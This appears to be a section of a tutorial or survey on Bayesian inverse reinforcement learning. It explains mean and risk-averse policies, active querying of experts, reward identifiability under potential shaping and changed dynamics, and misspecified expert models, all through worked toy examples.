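A learner with a posterior over reward functions still needs a single policy. The simplest choice is the mean policy, which is optimal for the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir justify this choice in their Theorem 3.

Fix a policy π and a starting state s. Let d(s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′, so that a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The value of the policy is then

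V^π(s, R) = Σ d(s′) R(s′),

where the sum runs over all states. In matrix form, the values for all starting states are V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R, where T^π contains the transition probabilities under π. The visits depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward, so value is linear in the reward. Taking the average over the posterior gives

E[V^π(s, R)] = Σ d(s′) E[R(s′)] = V^π(s, E[R]).

The policy's average value over all candidate rewards therefore equals its value in a single MDP with the mean reward. An MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the optimal policy for the mean reward also has the highest average value from every starting state. The loss of a policy is V\*(s, R) − V^π(s, R), or how far it falls short of the best possible value. The learner's policy doesn't affect V\*, so maximising the average value also minimises the expected loss.

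When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the dot product of the weights and the policy's expected feature counts (Brown and Niekum). The learner then needs only the posterior mean of each weight.

Ramachandran and Amir combine the losses from different starting states using a p-norm and claim the theorem for every p. Their proof works for p = 1, where the losses add up, but the theorem can fail for other norms. One counterexample has two separate forks and two equally likely rewards, X and Y. At the first fork, going left is better by 3 under X and worse by 2 under Y. At the second, going left is worse by 10 under X and better by 12 under Y. The mean policy goes left at both forks. If only the larger of the two losses counts (p = ∞), its expected loss is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Going right at the first fork and left at the second gives (10 + 0)/2 = 5. This does not affect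 a learner that maximizes expected reward, because expected losses add up.

The other conditions matter more in practice:

- The learner must know the dynamics of the environment it will act in. If it is uncertain about them too, the visits d(s′) are also random, and the average of the products need not equal the product of the averages.
- It must be indifferent to risk, so that a certain 5 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 10.
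- It must expect no further information about the reward while it acts. Otherwise it might do better by finding out more first.

Even then, the average is over the learner's own posterior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result under the true reward.

None of these steps requires the learner to act in the expert's environment. If the transition probabilities differ, the visits change, but the value is still a sum of visits times rewards. A risk-neutral learner should therefore keep the mean reward it inferred from the old environment and plan again with the new dynamics. Ramachandran and Amir left open how robust the result would be if the expert's and the learner's transitions differed. Linearity shows how to plan in that case, but, as with the flooded lane, the old demonstrations may not have revealed enough about the rewards that matter.

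In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the same property for new dynamics combined with a limit on costs. They start from the set of all rewards that fit the expert's behaviour and show that planning with the average reward of a bounded part of this set gives the policy with the lowest average loss.

Lazzati and Metelli also criticise the usual uniform prior, because treating all rewards in a range as equally likely doesn't make all policies equally likely. At the original fork, for example, a reward for mud drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 makes the muddy route optimal 59% of the time. They propose priors that remove this bias. But such a prior has to depend on the environment, since the dynamics determine which rewards make a policy optimal, whereas a walker's dislike of mud presumably doesn't change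 when someone moves the path.

### The mud example at a new fork

Suppose the learner reaches a different fork, where the short route again crosses one mud tile but the dry route has seven tiles instead of three. The dry route is worth 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78, and the muddy route is still worth m + 9. The muddy route is better if m is 0 or −2, but worse if m is −5.

| | After one long walk | After two | After three |
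| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the dry route is better | 57% | 73% | 82% |
| Mean value of the muddy route | 5.47 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Value of the dry route | 4.78 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| Choice when copying the expert | dry | dry | dry |
| Choice under the most probable reward | dry | dry | dry |
| Choice under the mean reward | mud | mud | dry |

After two demonstrations, the mean policy crosses the mud even though the dry route is probably better, because crossing could gain more than it could lose. Crossing is worse than the dry route by 0.78 if m is −5, but better by 2.22 if m is −2 and by 4.22 if m is 0. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains are slightly larger than the loss. The third demonstration makes −5 likely enough to reverse the choice.

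The expert's action doesn't show whether a long detour is worthwhile, since a walker who makes a short detour around mud may not make a long one. The example also doesn't show that the mean policy is right. If the true value of m is −5, a learner that copied the expert would do better after one or two walks.

### Cautious policies

When a bad outcome would be unacceptable, a learner may prefer a cautious policy, which gives extra weight to unfavourable rewards. Brown and colleagues compare a car that encounters an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner has less need for caution.

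The most extreme approach is to maximise the worst-case reward. In the mud example, the worst case is always m = −5, in which the muddy route is worth 4, so a worst-case planner takes the dry route. It would do so even after seeing the expert cross the mud a hundred times, because the Boltzmann model never reduces the probability that m = −5 to zero.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the probabilities into account by averaging over a given fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. By this measure, the muddy route is worth 4 after one, two or three long walks, because the probability of −5 is well above 10% each time. But if the expert often crossed the mud, the probability of −5 would fall and the CVaR of the muddy route would rise.

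Brown and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

λ × (mean value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ = 1 gives the mean policy and λ = 0 a purely cautious one. Because value is linear in the visits for every sampled reward, a computer can find the best policy by linear programming, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The result can be a policy that chooses at random between actions as a hedge. CVaR requires the full set of sampled rewards, so here the posterior mean is not enough.

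A simpler rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, the learner knows the reward of every tile on a small grid except one, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The single demonstration is consistent with either crossing or avoiding this tile. Under the posterior mean, crossing has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2. When the learner subtracts two standard deviations, crossing falls to 2.7 and the learner goes around.

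This rule can be more pessimistic than the worst case. After one long walk, the mean for mud minus one standard deviation is −5.31, although the prior rules out anything below −5.

The cautious choice also depends on what the learner compares its reward with. At the new fork, a planner that maximises its worst-case reward takes the dry route. Lazzati and Metelli describe other worst-case methods, which minimise the largest possible loss relative to the best policy. Crossing the mud loses at most 0.78, while the dry route could lose 4.22 if mud turned out to be harmless. If a planner using this second criterion had to pick one route, it would cross the mud, and three long walks wouldn't change its choice.

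Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that adding the same constant to the features of every option can change a worst-case planner's choice, although it makes no difference to a mean policy. They therefore measure rewards against a reference point, such as the starting state or typical behaviour in training. The planner can also compute the worst case over a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one tile of gravel and one of sand, and one is worth −5 and the other 0, but the planner doesn't know which. The worst case for the whole path is −5, but a planner that takes the worst case at each step gets −10.

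Brown and colleagues illustrate the effect of the reference point on a grid with red and white cells. The demonstrator stays on white cells and leaves the grid at the bottom right, so the demonstration doesn't show what to do in the top right corner. A planner that maximises the CVaR of total reward takes a short cut through a red cell, because white cells may carry a penalty too and the short cut crosses fewer cells. A planner that maximises the CVaR of its advantage over the demonstrator avoids red, because the demonstrator's reward doesn't depend on how bad red is. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper on the same approach, points out that a learner compared with the demonstrator in this way stays close to the demonstrator's behaviour where the rewards are uncertain, but can improve on it where the posterior clearly identifies good and bad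 states.

All cautious policies have a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unknown things because they might be lava will also avoid an unknown pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this problem.

### Asking the expert

Under a querying policy, the learner asks the expert for another demonstration when it could improve the learner's choice. After two long walks, the mean policy at the new fork has an expected loss of 0.57, so even perfect knowledge of m would reduce the loss by only 0.57 on average. Suppose that before choosing a route, the learner can watch the walker once more, at either the old fork or the new one.

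At the old fork, the walker has an 85% chance of taking the long route again, and the learner would then choose the dry route. If the walker takes the short route, the learner would cross the mud. On average, this observation raises the learner's expected reward by 0.21. At the new fork, the walker is about equally likely to take either route, and the learner would copy the walker's choice. This observation raises expected reward by 0.33 on average. It is more useful because the two remaining plausible values, −2 and −5, lead to different choices at the new fork, whereas a walker at the old fork would usually take the long route under either value.

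A learner can be uncertain about a reward and still know which action is best, so uncertainty alone is not enough reason to ask for a demonstration. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. In the second, each of two actions is worth either 2 or 3. The learner already knows what to do in the first state, but an older method based on uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities would still request a demonstration there. The paper's method, PAC-EIG, chooses the starting state from which a demonstration should reveal most about whether the learner's current actions are correct or nearly correct.

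They prove an upper bound on the expected number of questions before the learner has a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under its posterior. The bound is finite but very loose. With 100 states, four actions, β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 250 billion questions, while a version of the method needed at most 50 in a simulation on a 100-cell grid. The theorem therefore shows that the process ends, but it doesn't help estimate how much of an expert's time to set aside.

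Brown and Niekum suggest a way to decide whether to ask for more demonstrations. Their learner samples rewards from the posterior, computes the loss of its policy under each and derives an upper bound on, say, the 95th percentile of the loss. The calculation covers every possible starting state, including those without demonstrations. A hospital robot that has learned to lift patients could request more demonstrations until the bound is low enough. But any error in the posterior affects the bound, so the bound will be too low if the prior wrongly implies that an unfamiliar situation is harmless.

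### Why copying with a neural network is not the same

Sharing parameters across states can't be the whole advantage of learning a reward, because a neural network trained by behavioural cloning also shares them. If its inputs describe the ground ahead, it can learn to avoid mud in one place and then avoid it elsewhere.

The difference appears when the right action depends on consequences that vary from place to place. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the log-odds of taking a dry route with n tiles instead of the muddy one are

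10 × 0.9ⁿ − 9 − m.

A clone with 0.9ⁿ as one of its inputs could learn this formula from forks with different values of n, and would then make the same predictions as reward inference for such choices. But if all the demonstrations come from a fork with n = 3, the clone has no data on how the choice changes with n. The reward learner can still compute the effect of n because it is given the dynamics and the discount factor, and has to infer only m.

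Giving the clone the discounted value of each route as an input would require planning to compute that value, and it would have to be recomputed for every flooded lane or new path. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) similarly argues that cloning can often reproduce an expert's actions with less computation when the dynamics and incentives stay the same, but offers no principled way to predict what the expert would do if either changed.

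*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes imitation methods that use the dynamics in another way. They run the current policy in the environment and adjust it until its behaviour matches the expert's. This exposes the learner to its own mistakes and can correct the drift that affects cloned policies. A fair test of reward inference should therefore compare it with methods that also have access to the dynamics.

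## Theorems on what demonstrations leave undetermined

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In the mud example, the learner kept gaining information about m from further walks only because the designer had already fixed the goal's reward at 10 and the dry tiles' at 0. Without such fixed values, different reward functions can give every choice in every state the same probability, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

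Two papers work out which reward functions demonstrations cannot distinguish: *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Their main theorems assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly in every state, as if from infinitely many demonstrations. They also assume that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the correct model of how the expert chooses actions.

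### Potential shaping

Suppose an environment has two states, a valley and a ridge. In each, the walker can stay or move to the other, and moves always succeed. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and compare two reward functions:

| Action | View reward | Climb reward | Q-value, view | Q-value, climb | Probability under both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the valley | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 31% |
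| Climb to the ridge | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 69% |
| Stay on the ridge | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 94% |
| Descend to the valley | 0 | −10 | 7.2 | −2.8 | 6% |

The view reward and the climb reward describe people who behave identically, even though the first mildly dislikes climbing and enjoys being at the top, while the second loves the climb, gets nothing from the ridge and hates the descent.

The two reward functions differ by potential shaping. This transformation gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

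R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the potential is 0 in the valley and 10 on the ridge, so the reward for climbing becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8, and the reward for staying on the ridge becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. Along any path, each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts, so the total discounted reward changes only by −Φ of the starting state. Every Q-value in a state therefore falls by that state's potential, which is 10 on the ridge and 0 in the valley. The Boltzmann model depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so the policy doesn't change.

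Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined when rewards depend on the state and action. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities in the policy, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. The example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are free. One of them is harmless, since giving every state the same potential just adds a constant to all rewards.

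Cao and colleagues proved their result for the expert with a "soft" maximum, the model that Levine and colleagues used. They showed that for any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The policy alone therefore doesn't determine how good it is to be in one state compared with another.

If the reward can also depend on an action's outcome, reward can be moved between the possible outcomes without changing behaviour, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. For example, if a step on ice succeeds 80% of the time, a reward of 1 for either outcome has the same effect on behaviour as a reward of 2 for success and −3 for slipping. The reward for an outcome that never happens can take any value.

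Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. The same holds for the soft-maximum expert. Both results assume that the learner knows β. Otherwise it cannot determine the scale of the rewards either.

### What a perfectly optimal expert leaves open

As in the mud example, an expert who never makes mistakes reveals less. The learner can calculate that climbing is better by 0.8 because the expert in the valley climbs only 69% of the time. A perfectly optimal expert would always climb, whatever the size of the difference, so the learner couldn't calculate it.

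The theorem for optimal experts accordingly leaves much more open. Choose any value ψ(s) for each state, and then choose any rewards for which

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all the others. The expectation is over the next state s′. Every reward function built in this way has the same optimal actions as the original. The rewards for bad actions can be as low as one likes, so the expert's behaviour is consistent with a descent that is slightly disappointing and with one that is a catastrophe.

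Skalse and Abate show that, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions, demonstrations from an optimal expert can leave the ranking of policies undetermined even when the best policies are known. This matters for a learner that cannot carry out the best policy and needs to know which of the others comes closest. Even the set of best policies is certain only if the expert uses every optimal action. For example, an expert who always turns left at a fork where both directions are equally good gives the impression that left is better.

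### The environment of the demonstrations and a changed one

For a Boltzmann expert, this ambiguity doesn't matter if the learner acts in the same environment with the same discount factor, because all the reward functions that fit then rank all policies in the same order. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a more exact result for the soft-maximum expert, that the difference in value between two policies from any starting state is the same under every reward function that fits. In the ridge example, staying on the ridge forever is worth 10 more than descending and staying in the valley, under both the view reward (10 against 0) and the climb reward (0 against −10).

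The paper also notes that the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is a reward function that fits the expert's behavior. A clone that has learned those probabilities in every state therefore already provides a reward function good enough to compare any two policies in that environment. If the policy is fully known and the environment stays the same, inferring a more plausible reward does not improve these comparisons.

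The old demonstrations fit both the view reward and the climb reward, but the two can lead to different policies if the dynamics change. Suppose the path up to the ridge ices over, so that an attempt to climb succeeds one time in ten and otherwise leaves the walker in the valley. Assume that the table gives the reward for each action, whatever its outcome. Under the view reward, the climb is no longer worth attempting, so the best policy in the valley is to stay there. Under the climb reward, each attempt earns a reward of 8, so the best policy is to keep trying and, after a success, to go back down and start again.

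Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for those that rank policies identically, to 1, the distance between a reward function and its negative. Suppose the new dynamics differ from the old in at least one state, however slightly. Then for any policy the expert shows, there are two reward functions that both fit it perfectly but whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

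The proof is based on a lemma by Skalse and colleagues. According to the lemma, for any reward function and any choice of expected rewards in the new environment, some other reward function fits the old behaviour equally well and gives exactly the chosen expected reward to every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. For each action in each state, the old behaviour fixes the average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by their old probabilities. The chosen expected reward also fixes the average weighted by the new probabilities. As long as the old and new probabilities differ, some set of rewards gives both averages.

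For the step on ice, suppose the chance of success was 80% in the old environment and is 79% in the new one, and the expected reward in the old environment was 1. Rewards of 41 for success and −159 for slipping fit the old behaviour, since 0.8 × 41 − 0.2 × 159 = 1. In the new environment the expected reward is 0.79 × 41 − 0.21 × 159 = −1, so lowering the chance of success by one percentage point changes the step from attractive to unattractive.

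The example also shows that the theorem is a limited guide to practice. The theorem proves that a bad reward function exists among those that fit the demonstrations, but when the dynamics change only slightly, that function needs enormous rewards that nearly cancel. Few designers would think such rewards plausible, but only a prior can encode that judgment, because the function fits the demonstrations.

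Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the discount factor also removes the guarantee, provided that the walker's actions affect where it goes. If the learner shapes a reward with the old factor γ₁ and plans with a new factor γ₂, the potentials no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state s′ carries an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). If the ridge has a potential of −1,000 and γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, every step that ends on the ridge earns 10 less. The best policy is then to avoid the ridge, whereas under the view reward it is still to climb the ridge and stay there. This reversal again needs extreme rewards. If every reward has to lie between −10 and 10, the shaping potential can't be larger than 200 in size, and the same change of discount factor adds or removes at most 2 per step.

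### States missing from the demonstrations

All these theorems describe the best case, in which the learner knows the policy in every state. Recorded paths contain less.

A Boltzmann expert tries every action sooner or later, so unlimited demonstrations eventually cover every state reachable from the starting points. Skalse and colleagues proved that the only additional ambiguity concerns unreachable transitions. The gravel in the earlier example is unreachable because no route led to it from the fork.

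A perfectly optimal expert leaves more undetermined, because it never enters many of the states it could have entered. The rewards in those states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the expert to leave its usual course. For example, if an optimal walker always starts on a ridge and never leaves it, the learner can infer that the valley isn't worth the descent, but not what the walker would do in the valley.

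A Boltzmann expert leaves similar gaps when the number of demonstrations is finite, since a state that it enters once in a million demonstrations will usually be missing from a thousand. Skalse and colleagues note that if the learner's new environment has very different reachable states, the reward it uses there will mostly depend on the inductive bias of its algorithm. In Bayesian IRL, that bias is mainly the prior.

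### The prior decides between equivalent rewards

If two reward functions R and R′ give the same policy, they have the same likelihood for any demonstrations, and Bayes' rule reduces to

P(R | D) / P(R′ | D) = P(R) / P(R′).

The ratio stays the same however many walks the learner observes. Under a uniform prior between −10 and 10, the view reward and the climb reward are equally plausible. Under the Laplace prior with σ = 1, the view reward has about 3,000 times the density of the climb reward, because its absolute values add up to 2 instead of 18. Under this prior, the learner on the icy path will probably stay in the valley, but that choice depends on the designer's belief that large rewards are rare.

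A designer without such beliefs might choose a uniform prior over a range of rewards, but Lazzati and Metelli object that this prior favours some policies over others. They proved that the bias can arise with optimal, Boltzmann and soft-maximum experts.

Their alternative limits different quantities. Any reward function can be written as

R(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V(s) is the best achievable value from s, and the advantage A(s, a) is the Q-value of an action minus the best Q-value in that state. For a Boltzmann expert, the policy fixes A completely and leaves V completely free. Lazzati and Metelli put a uniform prior on the rewards for which V and A stay within fixed limits. Whatever the expert's policy is, V can then vary over the same range, so no policy has an advantage (provided that the limit on A is wide enough to include all the policies under consideration).

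This also makes the posterior mean easy to compute. The range for V is symmetric around zero, so V averages out, and only the advantage remains. Apart from a scale factor, the mean reward is

R̄(s, a) = log [π(a | s) / max π(b | s)],

where π is the expert's policy and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s. The learner can read this off the expert's action frequencies without any sampling or planning. In the ridge example, the mean reward is 0 for climbing, −0.8 for staying in the valley, 0 for staying on the ridge and −2.8 for descending.

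But the formula gives the expert's most frequent action in each state a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward. Always taking the most frequent action earns a total of 0, and no policy can earn more, whatever the dynamics or the discount factor. If the path ices over, this learner keeps trying to climb, because that was the expert's most frequent action. Without further constraints, planning with this reward gives the same actions as a clone that copies the expert's most frequent action.

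In simulations of less tidy cases, Lazzati and Metelli compared planning on the mean reward with a policy designed to repeat the expert's actions in the expert's states as closely as the new environment allowed. They used a ten-by-ten grid and reversed the controls in the new environment, so that the action for "left" moved the agent right. In some tests they also closed off certain cells. The two policies remained quite similar. The main difference was that the mimicking policy gave more weight to states the expert had visited often, while the mean reward treated all visited states alike.

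The method sets rewards by convention in states without demonstrations. The version for optimal experts gives every action in such a state a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, compared with 1 for a demonstrated action and 0 for a rejected one. The version for Boltzmann experts gives every action in such a state the lowest reward the estimator can return. A learner will therefore tend to avoid these states when it can, although the demonstrations contain no evidence that the states are bad.

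Lazzati and Metelli use their prior to find a compromise when nothing else is known, and don't claim that real experts' rewards follow it. But their result matters for Bayesian IRL in general, because it shows that averaging over the rewards leads back to copying the expert if the prior doesn't favor any policy and has no structure that links one state to another. In the mud example, the learner could do something at the new fork that the expert had never done because its designer had assumed that all mud has the same reward and had fixed all other rewards.

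### Restricting the reward functions

The simplest useful structure is a reward that depends only on the state, which Ramachandran and Amir chose. It rules out S′-redistribution and often potential shaping too. A shaped reward usually depends on the action, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. It can depend on the state alone only if, in each state, all actions give the same expected potential for the next state. In the ridge example, the valley and the ridge must therefore have the same potential, so one Boltzmann expert in one environment determines the reward up to a constant. If the walker in the table had a state-only reward, the learner could work out how the walker would behave on the icy path.

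The condition fails on a path where every action leads one step forward. The potentials of the states along the path are then unconstrained, so the learner can't tell which stretch of it the walker enjoys. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the condition in a form that a computer can check. The computer subtracts every other action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. With n states, the stacked matrix must have rank n − 1 for the condition to hold.

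Rewards that depend on the state and action, but not on the outcome, exclude S′-redistribution, so the lemma about changed dynamics no longer applies. They still allow potential shaping. The two rewards in the ridge example are of this kind.

Economists often solve the problem by assuming that the reward for one action is known in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this action an anchor action, typically doing nothing, and proves that knowing its reward determines a single reward function. The paper extends the method to other assumptions, such as a known average reward in each state. If a designer assumes that staying put has a reward of 0 everywhere, that singles out the climb reward in the table. But if the walker enjoys staying put for the view, the learner will infer the wrong climb reward with certainty, and no demonstration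 in that environment will contradict it.

Skalse and Abate make the same point about restrictions in general, which they say help only if the true reward is in the permitted class and the learner always returns a member of that class. They also discuss a probabilistic version that fits the Bayesian approach better. If the true reward is very likely to be simple, or to be zero in most states, and the learner looks for such a reward, then a guarantee that holds within that class holds with high probability overall.

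### Demonstrations in several environments

The other remedy is to watch the same expert, or experts with the same reward, under different conditions. On the icy path, a Boltzmann walker with the view reward would attempt the climb about 48% of the time, compared with more than 99% for one with the climb reward. A few demonstrations there would distinguish the two rewards, even though an unlimited number on the dry path could not.

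Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics are different enough. Rolland and colleagues expressed this requirement as another condition on the rank of a matrix. Each environment leaves one free number per state, so two environments leave 2n. But the reward for every state and action must be the same in both, which gives nk equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these equations have rank 2n − 1. The dry path and the icy path meet this condition, even though they differ in only one action in one state.

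Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they have different discount factors, under the same condition as for a state-only reward with one expert. But the learner must know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested the case where it doesn't, with two experts in a small test environment. For every pair of discount factors tried, some reward function reproduced both experts' policies, but about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

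Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments makes the reward fully identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. For example, a walker who can't influence the weather doesn't reveal through her actions whether she enjoys sunshine for its own sake. This ambiguity doesn't affect planning as long as the learner can't influence the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a given third environment, whether or not it is the true reward.

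A learner that can choose the environments needs fewer of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner able to impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a logarithmic number of experiments. Real experimenters have less freedom, but they can often move an obstacle or change a load.

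*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) applies this idea to Bayesian IRL. The posterior needs little modification because the likelihood is still a product over demonstrated choices, with the Q-values for each choice calculated from the dynamics under which the expert made it. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected loss, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this minimum loss is largest. If the largest of these losses reaches zero, the policy found for each environment is optimal there for every reward still possible under the posterior.

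One test of the method used a simulated maze with three goals, each with a reward of 1, and patches of lava with a reward of −1. The learner could place obstacles but couldn't move the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched the expert in the same maze each time found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go to the others. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all the goals, and some of the random mazes had no solution.

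For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with a collection of single estimates from adversarial IRL, a neural-network relative of maximum-entropy IRL. They tested it on a maze with continuous movement and on three simulated robots called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Each learner received 50 demonstrations in total. The researchers then changed the walls, the robots' bodies or the strength of gravity, and measured performance in ten environments that no learner had seen. In these results, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

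| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learning, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learning, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Imitation without rewards, random environments | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning rewards from chosen environments worked better than learning them from a single environment on all four tasks, as the theorems suggest. In a further test on the maze, extra demonstrations in one environment brought no significant improvement, while the learner that chose its environments kept improving until it had seen about 25. The benefit of choosing environments carefully is less clear, because random environments did about as well for Hopper and HalfCheetah, with differences within the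 margin of error.

On Swimmer, contrary to the general pattern, the cloned policy scored almost twice as high as the best reward learner, although it was trained on data from only one environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that policies copied from the expert were extremely robust to the tested changes in the robot's body and in gravity.

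## The assumptions about the expert, and theorems on what happens when they are false

The theorems in the previous section assume that the learner has the right model of how the expert chooses actions. If the model is wrong, more demonstrations make the learner more certain but not necessarily more accurate.

The posterior is proportional to the prior P(R) times one Boltzmann factor for each demonstrated choice, and each assumption about the expert enters this formula at a particular point:

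| Assumption | Where it enters | What goes wrong if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann rationality | The exponential form of each factor | The learner takes systematic mistakes for preferences |
| Known β | The multiplier of Q\* | All rewards come out too large or too small, or individual rewards are wrong if the prior fixes the scale |
| Known, constant discount factor | γ in Q\* | The learner takes impatience for a liking for whatever lies on the short route |
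| Known dynamics, which the expert also believes in | The transition probabilities in Q\* | The learner takes false beliefs for preferences |
| Indifference to risk | The expected value in Q\* | Caution looks like a dislike of the places where the risk occurs |
| Known options | The sum over available actions | The learner thinks the expert rejected options that the expert never considered |
| Fixed policy | The product over choices | Mistakes that an expert made while still learning count as much as later choices |
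| Reward depends only on the current state and action | R in Q\* | Sensible responses to earlier events look like random errors |
| True reward inside the prior's support | P(R) | The posterior settles on a wrong reward |
| Expert is acting, not teaching | Q\* counts only the expert's own reward | The learner takes exaggeration for a strong preference |

Some of these errors are easy to make. If a walker has never noticed the short route and takes the long one three times, the learner's probability for m = −5 still rises to 82%, as before, although the walks are no evidence about m. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that assuming the wrong set of options can sometimes be catastrophic.

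Teaching can mislead the learner in a similar way. Suppose a walker with m = −2 wants to show a child that mud is unpleasant. At the fork with seven dry tiles, she takes the dry route, which she would choose only about 10% of the time when walking for herself. From this one walk, a learner with equal priors on m = 0, −2 and −5 gives −5 a probability of 86%.

### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

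*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which false assumptions about the expert a learner can tolerate. The expert turns its reward into a policy in one way, while the learner assumes another. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner returns a reward that would have produced the observed policy if the learner's assumption were true. The learner can tolerate a false assumption if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

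A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies whenever the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The exact probabilities don't matter, because the learner gives the highest Q-value to the actions the expert takes most often.

The right ranking of all policies is harder to recover. For example, a walker with m = −5 might take the better route 90% of the time, however much is at stake. The dry route is better by 3.29 at the fork with three dry tiles and by 0.78 at the fork with seven. A learner with β = 1 and a separate reward for every action will infer a difference of 2.2 at both forks, because a Boltzmann expert with that β would choose correctly 90% of the time if the difference were 2.2. The learner will therefore wrongly conclude that a mistake is equally bad at either fork. Skalse and Abate prove that the ranking is guaranteed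 to be right only if the expert is also Boltzmann-rational, though possibly with a different β.

The optimality model, which assumes that the expert never errs, tolerates no misspecification. It treats every action the expert chose as optimal. If a walker with m = −5 crosses the mud once in a thousand walks, the learner must conclude that the two routes are equally good and that m is exactly −1.71.

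The soft-maximum model comes between the two. It still gives the right ranking if the weight on randomness, which plays the role of β, is wrong, but not if anything else is. A Boltzmann learner also cannot safely learn from a soft-maximum expert, because such an expert values having many options. The expert counts a place with ten actions worth 9 each as 9 + ln 10 ≈ 11.3, more than a place with a single action worth 10. It will usually choose the place with ten actions, and a Boltzmann learner will wrongly conclude that this place is better.

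The Boltzmann model's tolerance is only a limited advantage over cloning, because a clone that copies the expert's most frequent action also finds an optimal policy whenever the best actions are the most frequent. A good fit is not evidence for the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is explained by some reward, so the inferred reward is well defined even when it isn't the expert's.

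Sharing parameters between states can make such an error visible. Suppose the model assumes that m is the same at both forks. For the walker who is right 90% of the time, the estimate of m is −3.9 from the fork with three dry tiles and −6.4 from the fork with seven. With enough demonstrations, a designer who compares the two estimates would notice that the model is wrong.

### A wrong β

Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so a learner that is free to rescale its rewards can compensate for a wrong β without changing how it ranks policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same is true of the soft-maximum expert, provided the rescaled reward stays within the limits the learner allows.

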